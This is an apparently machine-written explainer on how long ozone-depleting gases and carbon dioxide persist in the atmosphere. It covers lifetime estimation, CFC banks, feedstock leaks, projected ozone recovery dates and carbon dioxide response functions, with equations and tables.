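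A CFC molecule survives until the air around it rises well into the stratosphere. Air enters the stratosphere mainly over the tropics, climbs slowly, spreads towards the poles and sinks again over several years. This circulation lifts roughly 4% of the atmosphere past an altitude of 18 km each year. Ultraviolet light breaks up about half of the CFC-11 in air that makes the trip, and about a quarter of the CFC-12. If c is the share of the atmosphere that rises each year and d is the share of the gas that light destroys on the way, then

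τ ≈ 1/(c × d)

This rough estimate gives 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12. CFC-12 lasts longer because it absorbs ultraviolet light less strongly and has to rise higher before the light destroys it quickly.

CFCs fit the one-box model well because the lower atmosphere mixes much faster than it loses them. Their lifetimes aren't perfectly constant, though, because the circulation varies from year to year, and most climate models predict it will speed up as the planet warms.

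### How scientists estimate the lifetimes

To calculate a lifetime, scientists need the burden and the rate of loss. The burden is easy to measure because a well-mixed gas has nearly the same concentration everywhere near the ground. The loss is much harder because it happens 20 km or more above the ground. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to estimate it from observations.

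One way to estimate the total loss of the gas starts with satellite measurements of how much there is at each altitude. Researchers then calculate how fast sunlight destroys it there, using laboratory measurements of how strongly it absorbs each wavelength. They multiply the amount by the rate at each altitude and add up the results over the whole stratosphere. The estimate is only as accurate as the calculated light levels, which depend on how much oxygen and ozone lie overhead.

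Another way compares two gases in the same air. The circulation carries all long-lived gases together, so near the bottom of the stratosphere a fall in one goes with a proportional fall in the other. The gas with the shorter lifetime falls by a larger percentage. Let C be a gas's concentration in the lower atmosphere and ΔC its fall between two samples of stratospheric air. Then, approximately,

τ₁/τ₂ = (C₁/C₂)/(ΔC₁/ΔC₂)

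In 2019 the lower atmosphere held 503 parts per trillion (ppt) of CFC-12 and 226 ppt of CFC-11, a ratio of 2.2. If CFC-12 fell by 11 ppt wherever CFC-11 fell by 10, it would last about twice as long as CFC-11, or 105 years if CFC-11 lasts 52. The method gives only the ratio of the two lifetimes, so any error in CFC-11's lifetime carries over to CFC-12's. Researchers also have to correct for changes in the gases' concentrations since the air left the ground.

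The remaining method, inversion, needs only surface measurements and an estimate of emissions. Suppose the air holds 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and that amount is falling by 45,000 tonnes a year. If emissions are 55,000 tonnes a year, the sinks must be removing 100,000 tonnes a year, and the lifetime is 53 years. If emissions are instead 70,000 tonnes, the sinks remove 115,000 and the lifetime is 46 years. An error in the emissions estimate therefore produces an error in the lifetime, and vice versa when researchers infer emissions from the lifetime.

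The assessments have had to rely on computer models alone for many of the less common gases. Tuffnell and colleagues replaced the modelled lifetimes of four such CFCs with estimates from stratospheric observations, using the relation between a gas's lifetime and the fraction of the gas that has broken down.

The 2006 and 2010 assessments put the lifetime of CFC-11 at 45 years and that of CFC-12 at 100. In 2013 SPARC, an international research programme on the stratosphere, reviewed all the methods and raised these figures to 52 years (range 43 to 67) and 102 years (range 88 to 122). The 2022 assessment still gives more than 100 years for CFC-12. The full text of the next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. Fifty years after emissions stop, 33% of the CFC-11 is left if its lifetime is 45 years, and 38% if it is 52. The projected recovery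 date has moved from 2049 to 2066, and Lickley and colleagues attribute about 3.5 years of that delay to revised lifetimes of CFC-11 and other gases.

Lifetimes also matter for catching violations of the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, and inferred that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Illicit production could explain this, but so could leaks from old equipment or a change in the circulation. An inaccurate lifetime could not explain a sudden rise, because it would shift the estimates for earlier years by about as much. It would, however, change the estimated level of emissions. With a burden of 5.3 million tonnes, moving the lifetime from 52 years to 45 adds about 16,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the suspected increase. Later studies traced at least half of the unexpected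 emissions to eastern Asia, where they probably came from new production in breach of the Montreal Protocol.

### Methyl chloroform under the same treaty

Methyl chloroform is a solvent that industry used for degreasing metal and cleaning electronics. Like CFC-11, it contains three chlorine atoms, but it also contains three hydrogen atoms, so hydroxyl destroys most of it in the lower atmosphere and its lifetime is about five years. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing both methyl chloroform and CFCs for most uses by the start of 1996, so the two can be compared unusually directly. The table gives approximate concentrations in ppt, with the 2019 measurements from the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The middle column gives the one-box model's predictions if all emissions had stopped in 1996.

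| Gas | Lifetime | 1996 | 2019, no emissions after 1996 | 2019, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | 5 years | 100 | 1 | 1.6 |
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 265 | 170 | 226 |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 535 | 430 | 503 |

In 23 years methyl chloroform fell by 98%, CFC-11 by 15% and CFC-12 by 6%. Most of the difference comes from their lifetimes, but some comes from continued CFC emissions. Developing countries could legally produce CFCs until 2010, and old equipment still leaks them. Methyl chloroform is a solvent that evaporates soon after use, so users had stored little that could escape later.

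The fast decline of methyl chloroform also let atmospheric chemists measure hydroxyl. A hydroxyl radical lasts only about a second, and its concentration varies so much from place to place that nobody can measure a global average directly. But once emissions of methyl chloroform had nearly stopped, chemists could calculate the gas's lifetime from how fast its concentration fell. A fall of 18% a year, for example, means a lifetime of five years. They could then calculate the average amount of hydroxyl in the air from that lifetime and laboratory measurements of how fast hydroxyl reacts with the gas. The residence time of 9.1 years for methane rests partly on this method. Lickley and colleagues note that chemists may still revise the lifetime of methyl chloroform if they improve the laboratory measurements or the estimate of hydroxyl, or collect more years of data.

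Methyl chloroform accounted for much of the early fall in chlorine. It dropped from a peak of about 130 ppt in 1992 to about 45 ppt in 2000. Each molecule contains three chlorine atoms, so this decline removed about 255 ppt of chlorine from the lower atmosphere. Total chlorine fell by less because CFC-12 and the HCFCs were still increasing.

In 2000, sinks were still removing about 27 ppt of chlorine a year as methyl chloroform. Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from all the gases under the treaty fell by only 15.4 ± 4.1 ppt a year, according to NOAA, and methyl chloroform could have contributed only 1 or 2 ppt of that. This fast-decaying gas was almost gone, so the rate of decline now depended mainly on the CFCs. Extrapolating from methyl chloroform's decline in the 1990s would have predicted recovery far too early.

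Short-lived gases outside the treaty offset a little of the progress. Chlorine from these gases, mostly of human origin, rose by 2.1 ± 0.6 ppt a year over the same period. The main one is dichloromethane, another solvent. Its current emissions remove about 1 Dobson unit of ozone, roughly 0.3% of the global average. Its lifetime is under six months, so NOAA expects the loss would reverse quickly if emissions ended.

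### From CFCs to chlorine that destroys ozone

The chlorine in an intact CFC molecule does not harm ozone. It becomes dangerous only when ultraviolet light frees it, and the share that light has freed depends on the gas and on how long the air has been in the stratosphere. Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) combines all of this in a single number:

EESC = a × (Σ_Cl nᵢ fᵢ ρᵢ + α Σ_Br nᵢ fᵢ ρᵢ)

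The first sum covers the gases that contain chlorine, and the second covers those that contain bromine. For each gas i, n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, and ρ is the concentration the gas would have in that part of the stratosphere if none of it had broken down. The share of CFC-11 that has broken down there is a, and f is the ratio of each gas's share to that of CFC-11. The number of chlorine atoms that would destroy as much ozone as one bromine atom is α, usually 60 at middle latitudes and 65 near the poles.

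Suppose half of the CFC-11 and a quarter of the CFC-12 has broken down, so that a is 0.5 and f is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.5 for CFC-12. At the 2019 concentrations, CFC-11 contributes 226 × 3 × 0.5, or 339 ppt, and CFC-12 contributes 503 × 2 × 0.25, or 252 ppt. The air holds more than twice as much CFC-12, but CFC-11 does more damage for now because it breaks down faster. The air also holds about 3.3 ppt of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas with one bromine atom per molecule. If a quarter of it has broken down, bromine's factor of 60 makes its contribution 3.3 × 60 × 0.25, or about 50 ppt.

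This example ignores the time the air takes to travel. Air in the stratosphere entered it years ago, with the concentrations of that time, and different parcels have taken different routes. So the assessments average over the ages of the air:

ρ(t) = ∫₀^∞ C(t − s) G(s) ds

Here C is the concentration in air entering the stratosphere, s is the air's age, measured from when it entered, and G(s) is the distribution of those ages. The 2006 and 2010 assessments used a single age of three years for all the air. The 2022 assessment uses a range of ages and gives older air more weight, because more of the CFCs in it have broken down.

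Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1993, but ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere didn't peak until around 2000. For a gas in exponential decline, a lag of s years makes ρ equal to the current concentration near the ground multiplied by exp(s/τ). With a five-year lag, ρ is 10% higher than the concentration near the ground for CFC-11, but 2.7 times as high for methyl chloroform. A fixed lag delays the decline of each gas without slowing it.

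### Why recovery means a return to 1980

To forecast recovery, the assessments project the 16 main ozone-depleting gases with a one-box model, a year at a time:

C(t) = C(t − 1) e^(−1/τ) + A E(t − 1) τ (1 − e^(−1/τ))

The first term is the amount that remains from the previous year, which is 98.1% of that year's concentration for CFC-11, 99.0% for CFC-12 and 81.9% for methyl chloroform. The second is what remains of the current year's emissions, E, which the factor A converts from tonnes to concentration. The assessments then combine the gases into EESC and calculate the year when it returns to its 1980 level.

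Lickley and colleagues point out that ozone depletion had already begun by 1980, so the benchmark is a convention, but it has practical advantages. The year falls before the ozone hole appeared, and satellites had begun measuring ozone continuously only in late 1978. A much stricter target would also take a very long time to reach, because each halving of the safe level adds decades.

The gases return to their 1980 levels at different times. In 1980 the air held roughly 160 ppt of CFC-11, 300 ppt of CFC-12 and 80 ppt of methyl chloroform. If all emissions had stopped in 2019, CFC-11 would fall to 160 ppt around 2037 and CFC-12 to 300 ppt around 2072. Methyl chloroform fell below its 1980 level in the late 1990s and has almost vanished since, so it now contributes nearly 240 ppt less chlorine than in 1980. Total EESC can therefore return to its 1980 level before CFC-12 does.

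The benchmark also makes the projected date sensitive to the assumed lag. Chlorine was rising fast before 1980, so a longer lag means the stratosphere of 1980 held air from an earlier time, with less chlorine, which lowers the target. If chlorine was rising by a fraction g a year before 1980 and falls by a fraction d a year as it approaches that level again, each extra year of lag postpones the projected return by about 1 + g/d years. With a rise of 4% and a fall of 1%, that is five years. This helps explain why the delay between the 2006 and 2022 projections shrinks from 17 years to 12.6 when Lickley and colleagues apply the same EESC formula to both.

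Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to Montzka in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). At that average pace, they would reach that level around 2075, though this estimate is rough because methyl chloroform sped up the early decline. The 2022 assessment expected Antarctic ozone itself to recover around 2066, and The Pulse of NH reported in 2026 that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

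Elsewhere, ozone should recover well before the chlorine has gone. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2045 in the Arctic and around 2040 on average between 60°N and 60°S, although EESC at middle latitudes would not do so until 2066. Rising carbon dioxide, another pollutant, cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there, and changes in the circulation add to the effect. Rising nitrous oxide partly offsets these gains by destroying ozone.

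## CFC banks: emissions that continue after production ends

Many CFC molecules made decades ago are still inside insulating foam, refrigerators, air conditioners and storage tanks, and their lifetime of 52 or 102 years begins only when they reach the air. Atmospheric chemists call this stored amount a bank. The Montreal Protocol ended CFC production for most uses by 2010, but it doesn't prohibit emissions from banks. Banning production leaves the bank in place, much as withdrawing an AI model leaves any stored copies intact.

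### How foam, refrigerators and stockpiles leak

In the 1970s most CFCs escaped soon after production, because manufacturers used them in spray cans, spray foam and solvents. As those uses ended, a growing share went into products designed to keep the gas in. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) estimates that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced in the 1990s went into banks.

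Closed-cell foam consists of tiny sealed bubbles, which manufacturers filled with CFC-11 because it insulates better than air. The gas seeps out through the bubble walls over decades, but shredding the foam breaks the bubbles and releases much of the gas at once. A household refrigerator has a welded cooling circuit, so most of its CFC-12 stays inside until someone punctures the circuit or scraps the refrigerator. Larger cooling systems and car air conditioners have joints and seals that leak continuously. Stockpiled gas mostly stays in its tanks until technicians use it to refill leaky equipment.

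*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) groups these products by how fast they leak. Spray cans and open-cell foam lose all their gas within two years. Cooling systems with joints and seals lose about 10–20% each year, and closed-cell foam can lose as little as 2%. Most of the remaining CFC-11 is therefore in foam, and most of the remaining CFC-12 is in cooling equipment. HCFCs make up about 77% of all banked gas by mass. When the gases are weighted by how much they can harm ozone, however, CFC-11 and CFC-12 together account for 46% of the banks, and fire-extinguishing halons for another 46%.

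### The bank equations

The ozone assessments calculate emissions from two equations, which they apply year by year to each gas. Let K be the bank, P the year's production, r the release fraction (the share of the bank that escapes each year) and d the share of new production that escapes in the year it is made. Then

E(t) = r K(t) + d P(t)

K(t + 1) = (1 − r) K(t) + (1 − d) P(t)

The first equation gives the year's emissions, which enter the one-box model of the atmosphere. The second gives the bank at the start of the next year, which is what hasn't leaked plus what manufacturers have added.

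When production stops, P is zero and only the leak remains. In continuous form, the bank and the burden then follow

dK/dt = −rK and dB/dt = rK − B/τ

Starting from a bank K₀ and a burden B₀, the solution is

B(t) = B₀ e^(−t/τ) + K₀ × r/(r − 1/τ) × (e^(−t/τ) − e^(−rt))

The first term is the decay of the gas already in the air. The second is the bank's contribution, which starts at zero, rises as gas leaks out and eventually falls.

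If all the banked gas eventually escapes, a slow leak delays the harm without reducing it. Each tonne still spends τ years in the air on average, so the committed exposure is (B₀ + K₀)τ whatever the release fraction. As with lead in soil, the slower process sets the long-run pace of recovery, whether that is the leak or removal from the air. A foam that leaks 2% a year keeps its gas for 50 years on average. Even if a replacement gas in the same foam lasted only ten years in the air, the amount in the air would eventually fall by only about 2% a year.

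### CFC-11 with and without its bank

Lickley and colleagues' 2020 projections imply that 1.32 million tonnes of the CFC-11 banked in 2020 will escape into the air by 2100. If 3% of the bank escapes each year, which is close to the 2022 study's estimate, 9% would remain in 2100, so the bank must have held about 1.45 million tonnes in 2020. At that rate, it would leak 32,000 tonnes in 2030, which matches the 2020 paper's projection.

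The air held roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 at that time. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so sinks removed about 102,000 tonnes a year, and emissions from the bank replaced about 43,000 tonnes of that. The table shows how the amount in the air changes after that, in millions of tonnes, assuming no production after 2020.

| Year | Left in the bank | Burden if the bank had vanished in 2020 | Burden if the bank leaks |
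|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.45 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 2040 | 0.80 | 3.61 | 4.14 |
| 2060 | 0.44 | 2.46 | 3.11 |
| 2080 | 0.24 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| 2100 | 0.13 | 1.14 | 1.64 |

The bank's contribution peaks at about 0.65 million tonnes around 2061, when more than two thirds of the bank has leaked. That contribution then declines more slowly than the rest of the burden.

How long the bank delays recovery depends on the level chosen as safe. In 1980, the atmosphere held about 160 ppt of CFC-11, or 3.75 million tonnes. The burden would return to that amount in 18 years without the bank and 27 years with it. A 90% fall would take 120 years without the bank and 144 years with it. Destroying half the bank in 2020 would have shortened the return to the 1980 level from 27 years to 22.

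These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. The bank estimate assumes an average CFC-11 lifetime of 63 years between 1955 and 2016, and a shorter lifetime would imply a smaller bank.

### Three ways to estimate a bank

Nobody can measure the gas in every building and refrigerator, so researchers have to infer how much is in the bank. The oldest method subtracts all past emissions from all past production and assumes that the rest is in the bank. Production figures come from industry and government reports. Researchers estimate emissions from the measured amount of the gas in the atmosphere and its lifetime there.

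This method is sensitive to small errors because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. Reported CFC-11 production totals roughly 9.5 million tonnes, and the method gives a bank of about 1 million tonnes around 2010. If countries had produced 5% more than they reported, the extra would be nearly half a million tonnes, almost all of it in the bank. In the 2020 paper, raising production by 5% makes the estimated bank about 50% larger, and raising it by 10% doubles the estimate.

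An error in the atmospheric lifetime matters as much, because a longer lifetime implies lower past emissions and so a larger bank. The calculated CFC-11 bank was empty by 2010 with a lifetime of 45 years, but still held about 1 million tonnes with lifetimes averaging 63 years.

Analysts can avoid this subtraction by taking an inventory of equipment. They add up sales of refrigerators, foam and other products, estimate how much gas each contained and apply a leak rate to each type. Inventories published in the mid-2000s gave much larger estimates of the banks than the subtraction method did. But inventories depend on sales reports and assumed leak rates, and analysts compare the results with atmospheric measurements only as a rough check.

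The 2006 assessment switched to inventory figures. The 2010, 2014 and 2018 assessments started from an inventory estimate for 2008 and used subtraction for later years, so errors again built up each year. By 2018 this method implied that the CFC-12 bank was exhausted, but the 2020 paper found that a substantial bank probably remained.

The combined method also moved the projected recovery date earlier when measured concentrations of CFC-11 were higher than expected, as Lickley and colleagues show in their 2024 study of the assessments. The assessments treated reported production as exact, so they attributed the extra CFC-11 to banks leaking faster, which would empty the banks sooner.

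The Bayesian method treats production, leak rates and immediate losses as uncertain. Researchers give each a range of plausible values and run the bank equations and the one-box model with many combinations drawn from those ranges. They give the most weight to the combinations that best reproduce the measured concentrations. In 2022 Lickley and colleagues drew a million combinations and concluded that total production was probably 12% higher than reported for CFC-11 (range 9% to 13%), 9% higher for CFC-12 and 50% higher for halon-1211.

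Underreporting on this scale is plausible. Reported totals leave out gas that escapes during manufacturing, and in the 1980s unreported production in the Soviet Union accounted for about 20% of the world's CFC-11. Some of the apparent underreporting may instead come from errors in the assumed lifetimes, especially for halon-1211. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) estimated lifetimes and banks together in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* and found that all three main CFCs probably have shorter lifetimes than the recommended values.

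Estimates of bank size also depend on assumptions about when equipment is dismantled. The main 2022 model spreads dismantling over many years. A variant in which owners dismantle equipment at a fixed age gave a CFC-11 bank about 25% larger in 2020, with a release fraction of 2% instead of 3%, but that bank also shrank faster. The evidence for large banks is strong, but estimates of their size could easily be off by a quarter.

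### What the banks add to ozone loss and warming

The 2020 paper calculates that EESC over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in 2080 if the CFC banks were left to leak, in 2074 if they had all been destroyed in 2020, and in 2067 if they had all been destroyed in 2000. Leaving the banks alone after 2020 therefore delays the return by about six years, on top of the seven years already added by leaving them alone from 2000 to 2020.

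CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Between 2020 and 2100, the banks would emit the equivalent of about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 6 billion as CFC-11 and 3 billion as CFC-12. The European Union's pledged reductions between 2019 and 2030 are about 7 billion tonnes, according to the paper. Destroying the banks in 2000 would have avoided another 25 billion tonnes.

Both the six years and the 9 billion tonnes are upper limits on what recovery starting in 2020 could have achieved, because nobody could have collected every refrigerator and foam panel in a single year.

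### New CFC-11 after the ban

Once production has stopped, a bank's emissions should fall every year as the bank shrinks. In the 2020 paper, leaks from the bank could account for CFC-11 emissions up to 2012, but even with generous uncertainties they could not explain the post-2012 rise that Montzka and his colleagues had detected.

Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source. They record higher concentrations when air arrives from a region that is emitting the gas, and researchers can use weather data to calculate where that air came from. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global increase. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride from the same area were also higher than expected. Both gases can escape from factories that make CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 was being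 produced there as well as used.

By 2020 the emissions had fallen, and MIT News' *Emissions of several ozone-depleting chemicals are larger than expected* reported that China appeared to have curbed the illegal production. Susan Solomon, an MIT atmospheric chemist and co-author of the 2020 paper, said bank leaks could explain the remaining emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The 2021 study is less reassuring because, using its shorter lifetimes, it estimates unexpected emissions in 2014–2016 at about 23,000 tonnes a year for CFC-11 and 18,000 for CFC-12.

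Even if the illegal production has ended, some of its emissions are still to come. Manufacturers had mainly used CFC-11 to make closed-cell foam, which keeps most of the gas. The 2020 paper assumes that only about 20% of the illegal production escaped at once, so for every tonne detected in the air, four more went into the bank. It estimates that this enlarged the bank by about 140,000 tonnes and would delay Antarctic recovery by roughly a year if production stopped in 2019. If the CFC-11 had gone into spray cans instead, emissions would have dropped soon after production stopped.

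In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of these emissions with a three-dimensional atmospheric model. In one scenario, producers made CFC-11 for foam and phased it out over ten years. This added about 15 ppt of CFC-11 to the air in the second half of the century and delayed the end of the ozone hole by two years. In another, total CFC-11 emissions stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year indefinitely, which caused a delay of 15 to 18 years. The release fraction hardly affected the first result, because nearly all the gas eventually escapes.

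### Why the projected recovery date moved from 2049 to 2066

The 2024 study traces how the assessments' estimated date for middle latitudes became 17 years later. The published dates stayed between 2046 and 2050 from the 2006 assessment to the 2018 one, then moved to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Lickley and colleagues found that under a single EESC formula, the date became two to four years later with each assessment, but changes to the formula had largely cancelled this delay until 2018. The table shows what caused the 12.6 years of delay that remain under one formula.

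| What changed between 2006 and 2022 | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Larger estimates of banks | 4 years |
| Longer lifetimes of CFC-11, CFC-12, halon-1301 and carbon tetrachloride | 3.5 years |
| Higher projected emissions of carbon tetrachloride | 3 years |
| Updated measurements of concentrations | 1 year |
| Changes for 12 other gases | 1 year |

The assessments misjudged future emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a gas that chemical companies once used to make CFCs and now use to make other products. The 2006 assessment assumed that emissions would fall from 65,000 tonnes in 2005 to zero by 2015, but in 2020 they were still about 45,000 tonnes. The 2022 assessment assumes that 15,000 tonnes a year will continue indefinitely after 2030. Because the gas has a lifetime of 30 years, the one-box model gives a permanent burden of 15,000 × 30, or 450,000 tonnes.

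### Leaks from permitted production

Carbon tetrachloride is one of several gases that companies may still produce as feedstock. The 0.5% figure for feedstock losses came from the treaty's technical panel, which assumed well-run factories. Negotiators also expected production to decline.

Emissions of CFC-113, a former cleaning solvent, were an early sign that this was wrong. Companies reported making about 131,000 tonnes of CFC-113 for feedstock in 2014, so a loss of 0.5% would have been about 700 tonnes. The 2020 paper inferred emissions of about 7,300 tonnes a year. Very little CFC-113 went into banks, so the difference couldn't have come from old equipment.

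Reimann and colleagues divide their typical loss of 3.6% into 2.5% during production, 0.5% during transport and storage, and 0.6% while the feedstock is converted into other products. For carbon tetrachloride they use 4.3%. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. According to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*, companies need feedstocks to make the refrigerants that replace older greenhouse gases and to make plastics, including some in the lithium-ion batteries of electric cars.

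Reimann and colleagues project that, at these rates, EESC at middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, a delay of seven years. With no feedstock emissions, it would return in 2065. Cutting losses to the 0.5% that negotiators originally assumed would therefore remove nearly all of the delay without requiring companies to stop using feedstock.

The projection depends heavily on future demand. It assumes that production of most feedstocks levels off after 2034. If production and emissions instead kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over 10 years. Losses of halon-1301, which companies use to make medicines and insecticides, are also uncertain. One estimate puts them at 26% of production, which would add another 4 years.

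Feedstock leaks could eventually matter more than banks, because a bank runs out while leaks continue for as long as companies make the chemicals. According to Reimann and colleagues, banks and other old sources would emit gases in 2050 that deplete about as much ozone as 15,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Feedstock losses at current rates would add the equivalent of 48,000 tonnes.

### Recovering and destroying the banks

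CFCs can be recovered and destroyed, but they are much easier to collect from some products than from others. Technicians can pump CFC-12 out of a cooling system and halon-1301 out of a fire extinguisher. Lickley and colleagues (2024) estimate that recovering all banked CFC-12 and halon-1301 would bring ozone recovery forward by about 3 years, compared with about 6 years for all banks.

CFC-11 in foam is harder to reach because the foam is inside walls, roofs and refrigerator doors, often glued to other materials. Solomon suggests removing the foam before a building is torn down and burying it in a landfill, where soil can break down some of the gas as it seeps out. Shredding the foam would release the gas to the air. The assumption that every banked tonne eventually reaches the atmosphere is therefore less likely to hold for buried foam.

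The cost of recovering the gas depends on how scattered it is and whether workers are already dismantling the product. Removing foam from a building still in use also removes insulation, which may increase emissions from heating and cooling, so the 2020 paper recommends comparing the full climate effects before removing foam early. For discarded products, the climate benefit alone could justify considerable expense. Over 100 years, a tonne of CFC-11 warms the climate as much as about 4,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of CFC-12 as much as about 10,200. If recovery and destruction cost a hypothetical $50 per kilogram, avoiding the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide would cost about $11 for CFC-11 and $5 for CFC-12.

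Governments have done much less about banks than about production. For years the assessments suggested that banks were too small to matter much, and policymakers left them alone. The European Union now requires builders who remove old foam panels to keep the gas from escaping as far as practicable. But worldwide progress is hard to judge, because in 2022 Lickley and colleagues knew of no published records of how much gas was destroyed when equipment was scrapped.

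Delay in collecting CFCs matters most for cooling systems, whose gas is the easiest to collect. A cooling system that leaks 10–20% of its gas a year and is not refilled loses between two thirds and nine tenths of it in a decade, while foam that leaks 3% a year loses about a quarter.

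## Carbon dioxide: why no single lifetime describes it

Carbon dioxide moves back and forth between the air, the ocean, plants and soil. Nothing in the air destroys it the way sunlight destroys CFCs, and only slow reactions with seabed sediments and rock take it out of circulation. A single molecule stays in the air for about five years, but the extra carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas raises the concentration for centuries, and part of it does so for many thousands of years. Published "lifetimes" therefore range from five years to tens of thousands of years.

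### Most of the carbon dioxide that leaves the air comes back

The air holds about 3,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Stallinga (2023), in *Residence Time vs. Adjustment Time of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, takes the gas's residence time to be 5 years, which means that natural processes remove about 681 billion tonnes a year. But they also return almost as much. In 2020 people emitted 38 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and the air gained only 20 billion, so natural processes removed 18 billion tonnes more than they released. On these figures, they released about 97% as much carbon dioxide as they removed.

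Plants take in carbon dioxide to grow, and most of that carbon returns to the air when they respire, burn or rot. At the sea surface, some molecules dissolve while others escape. When a molecule from the air swaps places with one from the water, the concentration in the air stays the same. In *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) trace much of the confusion about carbon dioxide to such exchanges. Some people use "lifetime" for the residence time and others for the adjustment time, and exchange shortens only the residence time.

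A simple estimate of the adjustment time divides the excess carbon dioxide in the air by the net amount removed each year. The air holds about 1,135 billion tonnes more than before industrialisation, and net removal is 18 billion tonnes a year, which gives about 63 years. Archer and colleagues get 50 to 100 years with older figures, but they warn that the result is misleading because net removal slows as the fast sinks fill up.

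The IPCC's first report, in 1990, included a table for policymakers that listed carbon dioxide's lifetime as 50 to 200 years, with a footnote saying that no single value could describe the process. The range described how long the air and the ocean take to come into balance, after which much of the added carbon dioxide is still in the air. The 1995 and 2001 reports lowered the bottom of the range to 5 years, apparently by mixing in the time a single molecule stays in the air before being exchanged. The 2007 report dropped the table, but by then many people had concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would last about a century.

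### The sinks in order of speed

The fastest sinks are plants, soil and the surface layer of the ocean. Most plants grow faster when the air holds more carbon dioxide, and they store some of the extra carbon in wood and soil. The land sink is hard to predict because warming also speeds up decay in the soil. In some model runs, the land eventually loses more carbon than it gained.

The surface ocean responds within a few years, but its chemistry limits how much carbon it can hold. Most of the carbon dioxide that dissolves in seawater reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate. About 90% of the inorganic carbon in seawater is bicarbonate, 9% is carbonate and 1% is dissolved carbon dioxide, the one form that can pass back into the air. As the water absorbs more, carbonate runs short and a larger share of the new carbon stays as dissolved gas. The Revelle factor, R, measures this effect as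 the percentage rise in dissolved carbon dioxide for each 1% rise in total inorganic carbon. It ranges from 8 to 15 across the open ocean, according to Köhler, Hauck and colleagues in *Comment on “Scrutinizing the carbon cycle and CO2 residence time”*.

When R is 10, a 10% rise in the air's carbon dioxide raises the water's carbon by only 1%. The surface layer holds about as much carbon as the air, so it takes up only about one tonne in every 11 that people add.

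The deep ocean is much larger, but carbon reaches it only as fast as surface water sinks or mixes downward, which takes centuries. At the end of this process the same chemistry decides how much stays in the air. Let A be the carbon in the air and S the carbon in the whole ocean. At balance, the percentage rise in A is R times the percentage rise in S, so

share left in the air = 1/(1 + S/(R × A))

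If the ocean holds 50 times as much carbon as the air and R is 10, 17% of the released carbon stays in the air. Without the carbonate chemistry, R would be 1 and only 2% would stay. R also rises as the ocean takes up carbon, so a larger release leaves a larger share in the air. Archer and colleagues compared nine models and found that about 20% remained after a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and about 35% after 5,000 billion, which is roughly the carbon in all fossil fuels. The larger release also took longer to come into balance, with a time constant of about 450 years instead of 250.

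Over the following millennia, the acidified water dissolves calcium carbonate, the material of shells, from the seabed and from rocks on land. This restores the ocean's carbonate, so the ocean can take up more carbon dioxide. The seabed's supply is limited because dissolved shells leave behind clay that covers the remaining carbonate. The last sink is the weathering of silicate rock. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide dissolves the rock, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in new limestone.

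| Sink | Time scale | Share of an addition still in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Plants, soil and surface ocean | Years to decades | About 60% after 20 years |
| Deep ocean | 200 to 2,000 years | 20–35% at balance |
| Calcium carbonate | 3,000 to 7,000 years | About 5% after 100,000 years |
| Silicate rock | Hundreds of thousands of years | About 2% after a million years |

The two smallest shares come from models that Köhler and colleagues cite. Nobody can directly check such a long forecast, but there is a geological precedent from about 55 million years ago, when a large and abrupt release of carbon warmed the planet and acidified the ocean. Isotopes in shells from deep-sea sediments indicate that recovery took about 150,000 years.

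### The response function

For the first thousand years, climate scientists use a formula. In *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013) ran 15 models and released the same pulse of carbon dioxide, all at once, into air that already held 389 parts per million (ppm). The pulse contained 100 billion tonnes of carbon, or 367 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly ten years of fossil-fuel emissions at the 2020 rate. They then tracked how much of it was left. The average result fits the sum of a constant and three exponentials, with t in years:

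share(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304)

The table gives each term's contribution, as a percentage of the pulse.

| Term | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 394-year term | 21.8 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| 37-year term | 21.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 4-year term | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
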